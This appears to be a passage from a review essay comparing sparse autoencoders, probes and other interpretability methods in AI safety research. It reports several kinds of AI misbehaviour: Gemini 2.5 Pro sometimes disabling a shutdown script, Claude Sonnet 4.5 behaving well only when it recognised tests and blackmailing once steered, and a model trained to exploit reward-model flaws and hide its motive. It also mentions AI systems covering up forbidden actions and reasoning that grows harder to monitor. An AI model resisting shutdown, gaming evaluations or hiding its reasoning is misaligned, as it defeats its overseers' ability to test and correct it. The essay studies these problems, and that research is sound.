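*Qwen-Scope* (2026) used the same multilingual toxicity data without training a classifier. It counted how often each feature was active on toxic and on clean examples, then used a small set of the features that best distinguished the two directly as a rule. The paper described the result as strong. Such a rule is easy to inspect, although choosing the features still requires labelled examples.

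The other favourable study, from OpenAI in April 2025, was *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025). It tested probes on GPT-4o, then one of the company's main models, for detecting harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Max-pooled SAE features generally beat raw last-token activations, except on film reviews when training data were scarce. Unlike Anthropic, Tillman and Mossing got this result without training the SAE on extra text about the task. Probes on raw activations did worse when the activations were max-pooled, which supports the argument that max-pooling them is a poor baseline.

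The gains were less reliable on unfamiliar data. Four tests moved probes between English and other languages, or between single messages and conversations. In two of them, SAE probes transferred worse than last-token probes that had scored similarly on familiar data. The baselines did not include attention pooling.

Tillman and Mossing also tested a method they called prompted probing, which the earlier comparisons had left out. They added a question after the text, such as whether it contained violence, and trained a linear probe on the model's activations at the end of the question. The question seems to make the model gather the relevant information in one place. Prompted probes needed the fewest labelled examples and transferred at least as well as plain ones in all four tests. They require extra computation for every text, so Tillman and Mossing recommended SAE probes where this was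 too much.

*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) extends the method to three families of open models and 13 benchmarks, and leaves each benchmark out of training in turn. The added question improved AUC by up to about 4 points and usually helped attention-pooled probes too.

### Whether the results conflict

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) caution against attributing the disagreement to pooling alone. Features did best where they covered the whole text and the baseline did not, but Gallifant and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues both examined pooling and reached different conclusions. Their studies also used different datasets and selected features differently. Gallifant and colleagues used the full set, while Kantamneni and colleagues used at most 128 in their main tests.

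The results need not contradict each other, because the two teams asked different questions. One found that features can beat a last-token probe on certain safety tasks, and the other found that they rarely add anything once a practitioner has several good baselines to choose from. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, explaining the remaining difference would take an experiment that varies the model, data, feature selection and classifier one at a time.

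## 2025 to 2026: should interpretability methods have to beat simple alternatives?

Anthropic's October 2024 report called raw activations a strong baseline for one application. In 2025, other researchers argued more generally that anyone who claims an interpretability method is useful should show that it achieves something that simpler methods do not.

For Kantamneni and colleagues, this meant choosing a task that matters outside interpretability, working as hard on the baselines as on the new method, and counting only what the new method adds to those baselines, as in the "quiver of arrows" procedure. They had learned this from several promising SAE results whose advantage disappeared when they looked harder for a good baseline. They still thought it reasonable to work on better SAEs, provided nobody took that work as evidence that current SAEs were useful.

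Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind set a slightly lower standard. They wanted a task that someone could describe "without making any reference to interpretability". An SAE would pass if it beat well-built baselines, or if it came close while differing from them in some non-trivial way. They reasoned that SAEs should already make something new possible if they are ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

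This reasoning is open to doubt, because a method might be useless until it is nearly complete. But Samuel Marks, an Anthropic interpretability researcher who criticised the classifier tests, made a similar assumption, that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already.

### Google DeepMind gives SAEs a lower priority

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that their team would do less research on SAEs, at least in the short term. They found their harmful-intent result disheartening, but wrote that it would not have been enough on its own. Other groups had reported disappointing results on probing, unlearning (removing knowledge from a model) and steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations). SAEs also had faults that were apparent even without comparison to a baseline. For example, some concepts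 had no feature, and some features stayed off when their concept was present.

Neel Nanda, a team member, said the decision was based on all this evidence together. He argued that if SAEs were a great advance, it should not be so hard to find good uses for them. That conclusion is reasonable after many failed attempts, but only if the researchers had been trying suitable tasks.

The team thought the field had invested too much in SAEs, but still expected them to help with exploring puzzling behaviour and finding flaws in datasets. It recommended that future research find out why SAEs fail on practical tasks, instead of concentrating on better reconstruction at a given level of sparsity.

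### Whether a classifier contest is a fair test

Marks doubted that the tasks were suitable. In Marks's view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. That could be false even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable concepts, with nothing missing. A classifier that used a few of the SAE's features might still not generalise much better than an ordinary probe.

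A reader of Google DeepMind's post explained one way a perfect SAE could lose to a probe. An SAE is supposed to find the model's own concepts, which may differ slightly from the labellers'. If the model's closest concept to harmful intent were "requests that sound threatening", a perfect SAE would represent that concept faithfully and match the labels less well than the probe. The reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request, because the model's own concepts should matter most there.

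Nanda replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so it counts against SAEs if probes can do it and SAEs cannot. Nanda would have accepted a narrow loss, but took the large gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. The two positions are partly compatible, because doing worse than probes on a task is a good reason not to use SAE features for it, but much weaker evidence that the SAE describes the model wrongly.

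Marks and Nanda also disagreed about what it implies when a linear probe beats an SAE. Marks argued that researchers who use only a probe's output, and never examine the direction it has learned, are not doing interpretability. In that case, the probe's win suggests that fewer tasks need interpretability of any kind, a broader conclusion than that SAEs are poor. But reading the text that a probe scores highly, as Kantamneni and colleagues did to find the punctuation shortcut, is arguably interpretability. A win for a probe used this way favors another interpretability method over SAEs.

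One of Nanda's colleagues compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which group similar data without labels but don't necessarily find the "true" groups. SAEs could suggest hypotheses about a model, but it was unclear whether they did this better than simpler methods, including black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. The colleague therefore wanted strong baselines in every new project. Marks largely agreed, and accepted that anyone who had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts had good reason to be disappointed.

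### Removing a known cue without labels for it

Marks considered a test fair when no available data could separate the unwanted concept from the wanted one. His main example was a classifier that predicts people's occupations from short biographies. If every nurse in the training data is a woman and every professor is a man, the classifier can score perfectly by learning gender, and no training example reveals the mistake. Biographies of male nurses would solve the problem, but in this test the researchers have neither these nor gender labels.

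Marks and colleagues had addressed this with a method called SHIFT. They used an SAE to break the classifier's evidence into features, picked out the ones that concerned gender, and switched them off. The user has to know that gender is the problem but needs no examples labelled for gender. SHIFT depends on a person understanding the features, whereas the features for the sparse probes in the 2025 contests were selected automatically, using labels.

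Later work found that a much simpler method, deleting gendered words from the biographies, also did well. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than it looked and became less confident that SHIFT would work on harder ones, but still thought the argument for this kind of task was sound. Deleting words works when a cue is contained in a few words that someone can list. Marks also gave an example with no such list, in which a model may answer with either what it believes or what it thinks the user believes, and its answers look the same whenever the two agree.

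Another commenter doubted that developers would often face this problem if they put serious effort into creating better data. This is a strong objection to the biography example, since male nurses are easy to find. It is weaker for the model's beliefs, because the people creating the data would have to know when the user is wrong, and on very difficult questions they may not.

Marks later wrote about how to choose tasks. *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* argues that solving a problem nobody else can solve, even a toy problem, is evidence that an insight is real. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* adds that standard machine learning is the better tool for problems that are easy to detect from a model's behaviour. Marks therefore also wanted interpretability to outperform other methods, but on tasks where there was reason to expect it to.

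### Proxy tasks and the simplest method first

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* extended the argument from SAEs to interpretability research in general. In its approach, researchers start with a goal that would help the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, such as detecting deception in future systems. Since those systems do not exist yet, researchers choose a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that should track progress towards the goal. A proxy is good if success on it would convince them that they were closer to the goal.

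They then start with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe, and develop something more complicated only if these fail. In one case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied, so they answered their question without examining its activations.

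Google DeepMind's team cited its own SAE research as a warning. It had spent much of 2024 improving reconstruction and sparsity, but could not say how low the reconstruction error had to be before SAEs became useful. The team felt it had learned far more from practical tasks.

A proxy can also mislead. The team's example was a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should now lie. It would score very well on a test full of such admissions but miss strategic deception. The team advised researchers to keep asking how their proxy might differ from the real goal, and to test on new kinds of data.

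Proxy tasks can also include work other than classifier contests, such as discovering a goal that someone has deliberately trained into a model, or predicting which change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. In one project the team supervised, every training example contained an unwanted cue, and the researchers had to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. They succeeded by removing the parts of the activations that corresponded to the unwanted concept. The task closely resembled the kind Marks had asked for.

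The team considered baselines crucial for research that proposes a new method. For research that explains a model's behaviour, it mainly asked for a successful prediction that was not obvious in advance, so such a study could be valuable without beating a baseline.

Jack Lindsey, who leads an interpretability team at Anthropic, put less weight on tasks. In Google DeepMind's account, he found them useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful during the research, and was wary of focusing on them too much. His team usually began with an interesting question and explored it with whatever tools it had. Google DeepMind considered the team unusually successful at this, but thought most researchers needed more structure because they lacked the team's early access to new models.

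Outside the companies, Barez, Haklay and colleagues argued in a position paper for judging interpretability by "actionability", meaning how far its insights lead to concrete decisions and interventions beyond interpretability research. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical essay, objects to this trend. It argues that interpretability methods have overhead that black-box baselines do not, so selecting for methods that beat those baselines may not select for the work that produced understanding. That is a real danger for methods that need years of development. But the essay's alternative, a commitment to understanding itself, requires a way to tell real understanding from a convincing story. Researchers proposed proxy tasks because they lacked one.

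### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Google DeepMind's main example of a simple method winning came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour on the model, and the rate of such behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one.

Lindsey's team responded with a steering vector. The simplest kind comes from two prompts that differ mainly in whether they suggest a test:

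v = a_test − a_control

Here a_test and a_control are the model's activations on the two prompts, so v roughly represents the idea of being tested. While the model works on an evaluation, researchers subtract a multiple of v from its activations h:

h′ = h − αv

The constant α sets the strength. With this change, Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly in about 8% of cases. Google DeepMind reported that the best vector came from a single pair of prompts and that SAEs did not beat it, although researchers had hoped SAEs would find cleaner directions for concepts.

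The 8% is an imprecise measure of how the model would behave in real use, because steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested and altering activations can have side effects. The case also shows why a score cannot always guide the research. Many vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but did not lead it to blackmail anyone. The purpose was to find out how often the model misbehaves, so choosing the vector that produced the most blackmail would have defeated it. The winning method also used the model's activations, so SAEs lost to another way of looking inside models.

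### Search and natural language autoencoders in audits

In another kind of test, researchers train a model to have a hidden goal and ask investigators to find it. An early audit of this kind at Anthropic seemed to be a success for SAEs. But semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, proved a good baseline when investigators could search the model's training data. Marks took this mainly as evidence that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than people had thought.

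Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, returned to this problem with a new method. Kantamneni had also led the 113-dataset comparison, and Marks and Lindsey were among the other authors. Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation vector and rebuilds it, but it uses ordinary text in between. One language model turns the activation h into a written explanation z, and a second model, R, tries to recover h from the text alone. Training reduces the average error:

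||h − R(z)||²

The researchers had AI agents audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model's training text included invented research about 52 preferences supposedly shared by reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and hide why. To succeed, an agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting flaws in how reward models score answers.

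Agents with an NLA could do this without access to any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably achieved. NLAs also raised the success rate when agents could search all the training data. SAEs did not reliably help in any setting. They revealed features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive behind them.

When agents could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented research, they often found the answer almost immediately, and NLAs added nothing. NLAs also did not help agents find significantly more of the individual habits. NLAs therefore helped most where search was impossible or ineffective.

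The comparison with SAEs somewhat favored the NLA. The researchers trained both tools on general text without the invented research, but they started the NLA as a copy of the audited model, which had already learned about that research. An auditor at an AI company could do the same, so the advantage is realistic, but it obscures how much of the improvement came from using text.

NLA explanations also contain many false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading them for recurring themes and checking the resulting ideas by other means. In a separate experiment, they used NLAs as a starting point for models that answer questions about activations. Simpler, cheaper training often worked just as well, and they concluded that NLAs were not currently the most practical choice for this purpose.

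### Single neurons as another simple alternative

SAEs also faced competition from neurons, the units they were supposed to replace. In the 2023 blind test on a one-layer model, the median neuron had been uninterpretable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features. The paper studied neurons in the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately and add their results to the residual stream.

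Shone and Dunlap (2026) then tested such neurons on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, as part of Anthropic's Fellows programme. They used open models and chose neurons by meaning, which they judged from the passages that most activated each neuron, automated descriptions and the neuron's effects on the model's output. They didn't need labels or have to train an extra network.

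The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as methods that require training. These results support part of Marks's argument, because looking inside the model helped mainly when there were no labels to train a classifier on. They also weaken the case for SAEs, because the model's own neurons may already be enough to find a relevant concept without labels.

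### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it too was changing direction. For years it had mainly tried to understand neural networks completely by breaking them down into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It concentrates on detecting misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

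Lindsey attributed the change to several developments. AI systems, including Claude, had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators needed to know what a model had been "thinking" when it acted, a natural question for interpretability. These reasons concern the growing need for safety work, not the comparisons between SAEs and probes, so the announcement is not evidence that the classifier results caused the change.

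Another of Lindsey's reasons is that black-box methods will probably become less reliable as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. One such method, reading a model's written reasoning, was among the simple methods that Google DeepMind recommended trying first, and it had been enough to explain Gemini's behaviour. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Nanda's colleague had given a similar reason in 2025 for continuing with interpretability, even though black-box methods could then answer many questions about why a model behaved as it did.
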